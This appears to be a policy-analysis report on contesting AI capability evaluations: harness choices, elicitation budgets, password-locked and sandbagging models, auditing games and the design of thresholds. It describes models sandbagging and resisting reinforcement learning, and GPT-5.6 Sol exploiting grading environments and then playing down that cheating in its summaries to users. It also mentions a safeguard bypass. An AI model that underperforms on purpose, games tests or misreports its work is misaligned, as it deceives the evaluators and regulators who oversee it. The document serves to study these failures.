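| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
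| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The first column shows a rerun of Meta's procedure, which roughly confirms its result for GPT-4 Turbo (0.02 against 0.05). Meta had run its test properly, but the test was weak. Twenty attempts with the old prompt raised the score to only 0.20, while a single attempt with Naptime, the new harness, raised it to 0.71 and ten raised it to 1.00. More attempts with the old prompt would probably never have reached 1.00, because every success in those reruns earned only half marks, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off around 0.50.

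Taking the best of twenty attempts is fair here because the harness can check each answer automatically, and so could an attacker.

The harness's benefit is less clear in the second category that Glazunov and Brand tested, advanced memory corruption. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.16 in both Meta's paper and the rerun. Google's team then added a standard tool that detects memory errors more consistently, and the score with the original prompt doubled to 0.32. That gain came from detecting more of the model's successes, since the model itself had no new help. With a single attempt, Naptime scored only 0.04 higher, but with twenty attempts it reached 0.76, against 0.42 for the original prompt.

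Then the team noticed that some of the generated programs had an unintended, much easier solution. After they removed it, Naptime's score with twenty attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55, and the original prompt's fell from 0.42 to 0.32. Naptime still scored higher, but about a fifth of the possible marks in its earlier result had depended on the easier solution.

Meta wrote the benchmark and published the low scores, and a security team at a rival company contested them. OpenAI, whose model gained the most, was not a party to the dispute, and no regulator took part. No release or safeguard depended on the result. The case is good evidence of what a harness can do, but we can't infer much from it about how a dispute would go if one side's product launch depended on the result.

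With its headline numbers, Google's team refuted only the claim that current models do badly on these tasks. Glazunov and Brand were nearly as cautious as Meta about whether such models mattered in practice, writing that the tools needed substantial progress before they could have a meaningful impact on security researchers' daily work. Isolated puzzles always contain a flaw, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look.

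In July, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) acknowledged that Meta's benchmark used a single bare prompt, that Naptime had shown tools and a harness could improve the results, and that Meta planned to explore both. The paper still used the bare-prompt test to report that Meta's new model, Llama 3 405B, beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% and had no breakthrough ability to exploit software.

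It also contains a more consequential negative finding. Meta ran Llama 3 models through a simulated network attack 85 times. Every attempt to exploit a flaw failed, and Meta judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks to be low. If the runs were independent, 85 failures put the 95% upper limit on the success rate at about 3.5%, but only for the simple procedure Meta used. Wan and colleagues warn that malicious users might do better if they fine-tuned the model or built an agent framework around it. Meta was publishing the model's weights, so anybody could try this, and Barnett and Thiergart's exception for misuse could hardly apply.

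### GPT-6 Astra and the puzzle games

The second case concerns ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. The benchmark doesn't test a dangerous capability, so the model's developer wants a high score, and it was the developer that complained of weak elicitation.

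The argument began with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time with only a list of past moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, in which the system summarises the older material. The score on the public practice games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces).

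The two settings roughly tripled the score on the public games, from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3%. News coverage compared the 38.3% with the 7.8% instead, which makes the gain look nearly fivefold.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, in effect defined an admissible procedure in his reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a provider had not developed for the benchmark and that all its customers could use. He granted that different settings for different providers might make comparisons unequal, but found this acceptable if everyone reported settings and costs clearly.

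When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published results from both kinds of harness on the same day. ARC Prize tested the model on its semi-private games, whereas OpenAI had used the public ones in July. With the Standard harness, the model chooses which notes to carry forward through a game. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

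| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

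Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in its best Standard harness run. ARC Prize treats the Standard figure, 62.7%, as the "apples-to-apples" comparison between providers. The adapter figure separately measures how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. ARC Prize now labels and reports both, and does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

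OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with the higher number and describes the benchmark as saturated. According to a footnote, OpenAI's harness changes two settings to better match real-world use, and the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The post's results table lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the official harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that these are different tests and that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the mismatch.

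TNW is right about the comparison, but its title goes too far if it suggests that the 99.9% has nothing to do with the model. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public set with the same two kinds of change. The 99.9% shows that Astra can play these games nearly perfectly under settings that any developer can use, and the 62.7% doesn't refute that. However, the 99.9% can't show how far Astra is ahead of a model tested without those settings. TNW also reports that Nvidia built a harness in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2%, cleared every level. Chollet's rule might not allow that harness, but Opus 5 could clearly do better than its official score.

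ARC Prize handled the dispute well. After publishing the low scores, it accepted OpenAI's general argument about settings and ran that kind of procedure itself on non-public games, so readers no longer had to take OpenAI's word for the result.

### A lower rerun: o3 on FrontierMath

In the third case, the independent score was lower than the developer's. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a then-unreleased reasoning model, had used a large amount of computing at run time to score above 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

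Epoch suggested several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used a later set of 290. The o3 that OpenAI released was also a different version from the one it had previewed.

Chance does not plausibly explain the gap between OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10%. With 180 and 290 problems, the scores have standard errors of about 3 and 2 points, and the gap is roughly four times the standard error of the difference. So the two organisations had measured different things. Refuting OpenAI's figure would have required rerunning the December model with the same harness and budget on comparable problems, which nobody outside the company could do. Epoch's result therefore neither refuted nor confirmed the claim about the December system. Epoch's 10% was more useful to a customer deciding whether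 to pay for the released o3.

### What a larger budget buys

Evaluators can use more compute at run time by allowing more attempts, longer attempts or more reasoning before each action, but these do not all have the same effect. In the memory-corruption category, before the shortcut was removed, Glazunov and Brand doubled the number of Naptime attempts from 20 to 40. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.53 to 0.67, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.60 to 0.68. Keeping 20 attempts but doubling the length of each from 16 steps to 32 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score to 0.76. Both changes double the maximum total number of steps, but longer attempts helped Gemini 1.5 Pro more.

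According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, performance typically levels off as thinking time increases. A developer might take such a plateau as the limit of what its model can do, but it shows only that more of the same budget will not help much under that procedure. It tells us little about how the model would score in a different harness. With Meta's original prompt and the better error detection, GPT-4 Turbo's memory-corruption score rose only from 0.40 to 0.42 between ten and twenty attempts, which looks very much like a ceiling, yet with Naptime it reached 0.76 on the same tasks. Astra's gains in the Standard harness were shrinking by the time it reached 62.7%, but with the adapter it scored above 96% at every setting.

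Money is also a confusing measure of budget. In the Standard harness, Astra's run at medium effort cost $48,090 and scored 38.6%, while its run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and scored 62.7%. This is probably because a model that works out a game early needs fewer moves and requests. ARC Prize found that, on the game and effort settings both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total. A spending cap would therefore not reliably stop the strongest procedures, and someone comparing two evaluations by cost might mistake the weaker one for the more thorough.

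### When more elicitation did not help

The case for stronger retests rests on the claim that more elicitation *usually* raises a score. It has clear exceptions.

A weak model may be unable to use a good harness. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved with Naptime on the buffer-overflow tasks, going from 0.19 to 0.21 with twenty attempts. Naptime requires a model to make several correct tool calls in a row, and Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models could not do this reliably. They also tried Mistral's models but gave up because they could not get the harness to work properly with that company's interface.

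In some tests the harness lowered the score. On memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.28 on one attempt with the original prompt and better error detection, and 0.26 with Naptime. Removing the shortcut widened the gap, to 0.27 against 0.22. With ten attempts, however, Naptime scored 0.51 against 0.32, so an evaluator who stopped after one attempt would have wrongly concluded that Naptime was the weaker procedure.

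Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 0.26 on the buffer-overflow tasks, even after twenty attempts with all of Naptime's tools, because the prompt was unclear. Following Meta's original, it never mentioned that the task was to find and exploit a vulnerability. Adding one sentence to the prompt raised the score to as high as 0.72.

More reasoning can also hurt. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort, a drop that ARC Prize doesn't explain. (With the adapter, maximum effort scored 1.3 points below high effort, but that gap may well be noise.) In a public competition on the same benchmark, one entry had its best run with all of its author's additions to the official template switched off (ARC Prize, 2026). The author had also found that checks on the public games predicted leaderboard results poorly, so the additions may have looked more useful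 in development than they were.

The asymmetry still holds, because an elaborate harness that scores badly doesn't lower the model's best score. But these exceptions show that neither side in a dispute should judge a retest by how elaborate its harness is. A developer that reports three weeks of harness building and no successes may have spent those weeks making its model perform worse. It should run the plain prompt alongside the elaborate harness and report both scores. It should also try the harness on a positive control, ideally one of its own models, since a harness may suit one company's models and not another's.

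### Thresholds that leave out the procedure

Suppose a law required safeguards for any model that scored 50% on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't specify how to run the test. Astra would be below the threshold in the Standard harness at medium effort, above it at high effort, and far above it in the Provider Adapter harness at any effort. If the threshold were instead 0.50 on Meta's buffer-overflow tasks, GPT-4 Turbo would be well below it after twenty attempts with the original prompt and well above it after one attempt with Naptime. A developer and a regulator could each publish accurate results for the same model and reach opposite findings.

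Existing definitions only partly specify the system being tested. OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability refers to a model equipped with tools, but it does not fix which tools, how many attempts or how much computing. These choices can greatly affect the result. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a benchmark on which one model's pass rate ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. They conclude that offensive capability belongs to the model, the harness and the evaluation protocol together.

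Riegler and colleagues also describe a dispute involving a government. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company disabled both for all customers to comply. As Anthropic understood it, the directive was prompted by someone bypassing a model's safeguards by asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. The company answered that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Both positions could be true, because the first concerns what a model did under a certain prompt and the second concerns how much that added to what was already available. Riegler and colleagues read the episode as a disagreement about measurement, made worse by the lack of a shared way to score such a finding. The government lifted the directive within the month, after its own researchers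 had tested the safeguards.

A threshold could avoid this by naming one procedure in full, as ARC Prize does with its Standard harness. Positive and negative findings would then both be claims about a single success rate, so either side could contest either finding by rerunning the procedure, and the asymmetry would disappear. However, a model could stay below the threshold under that procedure and still be dangerous in a harness that an attacker downloads the following month. A threshold that covers whatever a specified attacker could achieve with a specified budget keeps the asymmetry and is harder to test, but it is much closer to the danger that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

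## Experiments with capabilities known to be hidden

A stronger retest can show that an earlier test missed something, but not how much the retest itself missed, because nobody knows the model's best possible score. Researchers get around this by deliberately hiding a capability in a *password-locked model*, which they train to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and to perform like a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, and evaluators try to reach that score without the password.

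The usual measure is the share of the hidden performance that they recover:

recovered share = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, a retest that reaches 50% has recovered three quarters of the gap. Repeating this on many locked models gives an estimate of how often a procedure succeeds on models that have the capability. Kaur says laboratories almost never report such estimates.

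### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They locked open models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice exam questions and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, many written by GPT-4.

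On tasks that call for a long answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. On the code explanations, the score stayed well below the ceiling however many demonstrations the model was given, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

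The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score after such training is weaker evidence that the model lacks a capability than it appears to be.

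Demonstrations from one locked subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a subject the researchers had not locked were much less effective.

When nobody can write a good demonstration but somebody can grade the answers, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. This recovered most of the hidden performance on the two coding tasks, but it needed far more data than fine-tuning. One version used 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 graded answers, while fine-tuning had needed one demonstration or a handful. Reinforcement learning did worse on mathematics because the locked model so rarely produced a correct solution that there was little to reinforce. This makes it less useful for contesting negative findings, which are often about models that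 scored close to zero.

A model can also defeat reinforcement learning if it has been trained to resist. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built such models in *Exploration Hacking* and found that fine-tuning on good demonstrations still recovered the capability quickly. The same reinforcement learning worked on an ordinary model, so an evaluator who had checked the procedure that way would have been wrong to trust it on the resistant models.

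### Prompting and editing a model's internal activity

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on the same locked models, including "circuit-broken" ones, which had further training meant to make the hidden capability harder to reach. One method was activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) summarises the results: prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden capabilities, steering could not, and on code generation only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

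Le and colleagues then reached a different conclusion about steering. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between honest and sandbagging runs, then set the activity along that difference to its honest level rather than only pushing it in that direction. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered between 94% and 101% of the performance gap in eleven locked models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, without changing the weights. Two to five pairs of runs were enough to find the difference. On three of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, the method recovered 99%, 94% and 44% of the gap. It failed on circuit-broken models.

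These recovery rates depended on having the password. Le and colleagues used it to record what the locked models' activity looks like when they answer honestly, but an evaluator in a real dispute would not have it. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who knew the password would not need to elicit the capability. It replaces the honest runs with runs in which the evaluator writes the opening of the model's answer, which restores part of the suppressed capability without demonstrations or training.

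### The British auditing games

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Britain's AI Security Institute, working with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested evaluators who did not know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The team could compare each model with a small model it knew to be honest.

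In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine internal activity, but could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train them. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of 90% or more to each sandbagger and 50% or less to each honest model, and support its accusations with clear evidence. The table lists the probabilities it reported.

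| Model | What it was | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because of the rules for winning, but its errors were still serious. In the first phase it wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". Its one correct verdict in that phase, on Oak, was partly luck. The team was 75% confident that Oak was sandbagging on the hacking test, which was correct, but 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where Oak was honest.

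The blue team based most of its first-phase verdicts on prompting. It tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, looking for surprising gains. Cedar gained less from them than Yew or the small reference model did.

Fine-tuning worked much better. For each test, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger model solving a task, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password. The team ran out of time before it could do the same for tasks that involve tools, so it missed Oak. In a later test, with the identities known, one demonstration raised Oak's hacking score by 35 percentage points.

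Other kinds of training were less reliable. Training on demonstrations from one test raised Cedar's scores on most of the others but barely changed Oak's, since Oak sandbagged only on the hacking test. So an evaluator cannot assume that fine-tuning a model on harmless tasks will reveal what it hides on a dangerous one. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no hidden capabilities and lowered most scores, although it had worked on locked models in earlier studies, often with training data closer to the tests. Developers that rely mainly on a version of the model that never refuses may therefore miss hidden capabilities.

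### False alarms on honest models

Every method the blue team relied on produced false accusations. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised honest models' scores as much as sandbaggers'. An automated transcript reader reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab, partly because a score of 49.9% was so close to half. Tests of internal activity correctly flagged Cedar, but they also flagged Baobab because of its odd but harmless habits of speech.

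Yew is the most instructive case for regulators. It was a copy of the small reference model, altered only to look larger, so the blue team expected more from it and mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones. A developer whose expensive new model is mediocre at biology could face the same suspicion.

Fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on part of a reasoning test. Keeping the version from each training run that scored best on the test itself probably inflated these gains somewhat, for the reason given earlier about harness searches. Most models rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, but the opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win by repeating the demonstration.

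Random changes to a model's weights produce similar false alarms. Some researchers had hoped that adding noise would raise a dishonest model's score by disrupting its sandbagging, and lower an honest model's score. Taylor and colleagues found that the best score under noise was about 9% higher in relative terms when a model was sandbagging and 4% higher when it wasn't, though the results varied a good deal. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that a method based on such changes raised a half-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 39.9% to 61.2%. A model that small is unlikely to be scheming. The method also improved a base model whose training data and code are public and show no sign of sandbagging.

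Most of these alarms, though, are wrong only about the motive, not about the capability. If Baobab can answer 10% more of the science questions after one demonstration, and the gain holds on fresh questions, the first test underestimated it, whether or not it was hiding anything. A regulator contesting a negative finding needs to show only that the model reaches the threshold, and would be unwise to add that the model or its developer concealed the capability, because the evidence for that is much weaker. The tic-tac-toe result is different, because a memorised game would also mislead a regulator about the capability.

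### Did the training reveal the skill or teach it?

A developer can reply that the regulator's fine-tuning taught the model something new. The results for Oak partly support this reply. The password raised Oak's hacking score by 13 points, while the single demonstration raised it by 35, so the extra 22 points cannot all be performance that was hidden behind the password.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes a range of cases. At one end, training makes a model do reliably what it was already likely to do, or makes a rare but reachable behaviour common. Further along, search and feedback lead the model to strategies it would not otherwise have produced. At the far end, the model needs new information or tools. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction for prompts. Asking a model to translate like a professional is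 a fair way to bring out its ability in French, but putting a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not.

The amount of fine-tuning is evidence of whether it revealed a hidden capability or taught a new one. One worked example is unlikely to teach a model to break into computers, but fifty thousand might. A regulator can also run the same fine-tuning on a model known to lack the capability. If that model also reaches the threshold, the fine-tuning is teaching the skill.

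Whether it matters if a capability was hidden or newly trained depends on the threat. If attackers can fine-tune the model themselves, a capability they could easily add is as dangerous as one the model already had. If the developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, it has a better case for excluding skills that only the regulator's training created.

### Whether planted capabilities are a fair test

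The capabilities hidden by researchers in all these experiments may be unusually easy to find, because a model locked through light fine-tuning may differ only superficially from the original. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on small models (18 million parameters) that learned a toy task. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still only a small number of demonstrations.

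They give two other reasons for caution. In most of their main experiments they first trained the model to be good at the task, which may have made the hidden skill easier to elicit than a natural one would be. They also made the weak behaviour somewhat resemble the strong one, so reinforcement learning had a starting point.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) sharpens the objection by arguing that success on a model that is trivial to unlock shows the model's weakness rather than the method's strength. It describes test models that better resist both prompting and training. Results on the circuit-broken models support the same objection, because Le and colleagues' method recovered nearly everything from ordinary locked models but failed on these. Better test models can't solve the selection problem, however. Researchers can hide only capabilities they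 already know how to elicit, so no experiment of this kind covers a capability that nobody has yet elicited.

Planted capabilities may be harder to find than natural ones in other ways. The institute's red team trained its two sandbaggers directly to underperform, so they did not have to reason about it in the transcript, where a reader might notice. In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team identified one of two sandbaggers, had moderate suspicions of the other and accused no honest model. Capabilities missed through ordinary under-elicitation are easier still to find because nothing is hiding them, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash, adding one sentence to the prompt was enough.

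The experiments therefore probably overstate how easily testers can recover what a capable model hides of its own accord, while prompting's poor record in the British game probably makes ordinary mistakes in a harness look harder to correct than they are. The experiments also leave out tools. They measure the gap against what a model can do when given the password, so recovering 100% of it does not rule out a large further gain from a better harness.

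The samples are also small. Fine-tuning recovered the capability from both British sandbagging models, but two successes out of two are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true recovery rate as low as 22%. Le and colleagues' main test succeeded on eleven models out of eleven, which would raise the lower limit to 76% if those models were independent and typical of the ones regulators will have to judge. They are not independent, because researchers locked all of them in much the same way, and they are not typical, because none was a frontier model.

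### Standing in for an attacker, or bounding the model itself

Evaluators elicit capabilities for two purposes, which require different assumptions. One is to find out what human misusers could get the model to do, which is the misuse exception that Barnett and Thiergart allow. For this purpose, the evaluators must have at least as much skill, labour, time and data as the misusers. A hundred full-time testers could plausibly match a lone criminal, but not everyone who might download the weights. The developer must also repeat the tests as better harnesses and training methods appear.

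In the other case, evaluators want an upper limit on what the model might do by itself once it is in use. Being more skilled than a criminal does not help them much if the model performs badly during evaluation and well later. They have to argue either that the model is not deliberately underperforming or that their training would have stopped it from doing so.

The second argument can fail in several ways, and the experiments include examples of most of them. Training has nothing to correct unless the model underperforms on the training tasks as well as the test tasks, and Oak did not underperform on the training tasks. The demonstrations must be good enough that a model imitating them performs at full strength, and Llama 7B's were not. Training must also produce the better behaviour, which reinforcement learning on mathematics often failed to do.

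A failed retest can therefore be evidence that criminals could not get much help from a model, while leaving open what the model could do on its own. A developer that reports a negative finding should say whether it is about the help criminals could get or about what the model could do on its own.

### What a developer should be able to show

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute set out what a developer would have to show to argue that its model cannot seriously help with cyberattacks. They treat weak elicitation and sandbagging as separate ways the argument could fail, and consider sandbagging less relevant when misuse is the only concern.

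The developer should document its elicitation, and independent reviewers should see both that report and the transcripts of individual runs. If the threat is a sophisticated attacker, the testers should keep revising prompts, harness and fine-tuning until they no longer see spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. They should also watch public leaderboards for techniques they have missed. The template counts fine-tuning as limited evidence of thorough elicitation, because a state may hold better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws, and a model may be capable of a strategy that no human demonstration contains.

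Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for what the testers missed. If attackers would become dangerous at a score of 50%, the developer might claim absence only when its own score is below 30%. This margin protects against modest improvements in technique, but not against a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's with Naptime. Testers could not have predicted that jump from diminishing returns under the old prompt either.

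Independent review of transcripts will catch broken tools, refusals and misread instructions. The British game suggests it will not reliably catch sandbagging, because people who spent much of 160 hours on transcripts and prompts cleared Cedar and accused three honest models. A developer worried about sandbagging should therefore add to its file how often its procedure recovered the capability from test models known to be hiding it, and how much the same procedure raised the scores of honest models.

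### Who can challenge a negative finding

A negative finding is stronger evidence of absence when the elicitation method has been shown to detect the capability more reliably. In an invented example, fine-tuning brings out a capability in 90% of models that have it, prompting does so in 30%, and neither ever succeeds on a model that lacks it. Someone who starts at even odds should lower the probability that the model has the capability to about 9% if fine-tuning fails, but only to about 41% if prompting fails.

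The same figures apply to the challenger. A regulator that can only send prompts to a model would usually miss a hidden capability, and its failure to find one would add little support to the developer's claim. It could use the most reliable method in these experiments if it had permission to fine-tune the model. It would need the weights, or nearly equivalent access, to edit internal activity as Le and colleagues did. Withholding such access makes a developer's negative finding much harder to refute without making it more likely to be true. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can challenge the finding.

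In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information, which they think correspond to the different standards in the Code.

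Time can matter as much as access. The blue team had Oak's weights and permission to train it, but still missed its hidden capability because it needed a few more hours of work. A challenger also needs a person or a stronger model that can write a correct solution to the dangerous task. Without one, it has to rely on reinforcement learning, which is most likely to fail on models that score near zero.

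## GPT-5.6 Sol: when a recorded success may not count

Weak elicitation and sandbagging make scores too low, but cheating can make them too high. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and found that it cheated so often that METR could not tell how many of the model's successes to count (METR, 2026).

METR used more than a hundred software tasks. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%.

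### Three estimates from the same runs

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

METR defines cheating as a model raising its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had run in the same harness.

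*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR usually looks for cheating. METR runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. Unflagged runs keep their scores, so even the strict figure of 11.3 hours depends on how much cheating METR caught.

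METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. The largest, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks, far outside the range of the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, and that METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with this suite. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval for the middle figure extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

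The 11.3-hour figure counts every run with cheating as a failure, but the model might have succeeded honestly in some of those runs if the shortcut had not been there. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different figure.

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. More runs would narrow the intervals, but somebody would still have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheated. Whether that decision matters to a dispute depends on the threshold. If a law required safeguards for models with a horizon above 4 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably be over the threshold even if cheating counted as failure, and OpenAI would gain little by proving that it cheated. If the threshold were 100 hours, a positive finding would depend entirely on counting cheating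 as success.

METR based its conclusion about the model mostly on other evidence, combining further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This negative finding came from an independent evaluator but relied partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI could also have legally blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR reports that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

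OpenAI did not contest any of this. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats that the horizon was not robust and suggests that the cheating came from better instruction following and training the model to be persistent.

### Grounds for refuting a positive finding

If a regulator had instead announced the 270 hours as a positive finding, OpenAI could have refuted it without rerunning the model, by showing which successes came from cheating. The table lists this and other grounds on which a developer can challenge a recorded success. It doesn't cover the possibility that the best of many scores was high partly by luck, which a confirmation test on new tasks would reveal.

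| Ground | Record that would settle it | Would an exact repeat expose the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut | Transcript of the run, with the model's reasoning and every tool call | Usually not, because the shortcut is still there |
| The answer was in the training data | Task file with its publication date, and a search of the training data | Not if it uses the same tasks |
| The scorer accepted a wrong answer | Scoring code and the submitted answer | No |
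| A person supplied the decisive step | Log of everything people did before and during the run | Only if nobody helps the second time |
| The evaluators tested a different version | Model identifier that fixes the weights and settings | Only if it uses the version at issue |
| The task does not represent the capability | Task file and the wording of the threshold | No |

A developer that finds a shortcut in a transcript still has to show that it changed the result. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has auditors flag any attempt to cheat but mark a score as untrustworthy only if the behaviour changed the verdict. A model that looked for the hidden tests, found them blocked and then wrote a correct program would be flagged, but its score would still count. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) likewise records separately the benchmark's weakness, what the model did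 with it, and whether the score therefore overstates the model's capability.

The model's final message is poor evidence of whether it cheated. UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to the system card, the model often played down or omitted its cheating when it summarised its work for the user, even though it called this cheating in its private reasoning. If a regulator kept only the final answers, it could not defend its finding against the objection that the model had cheated, and the developer could not prove that objection.

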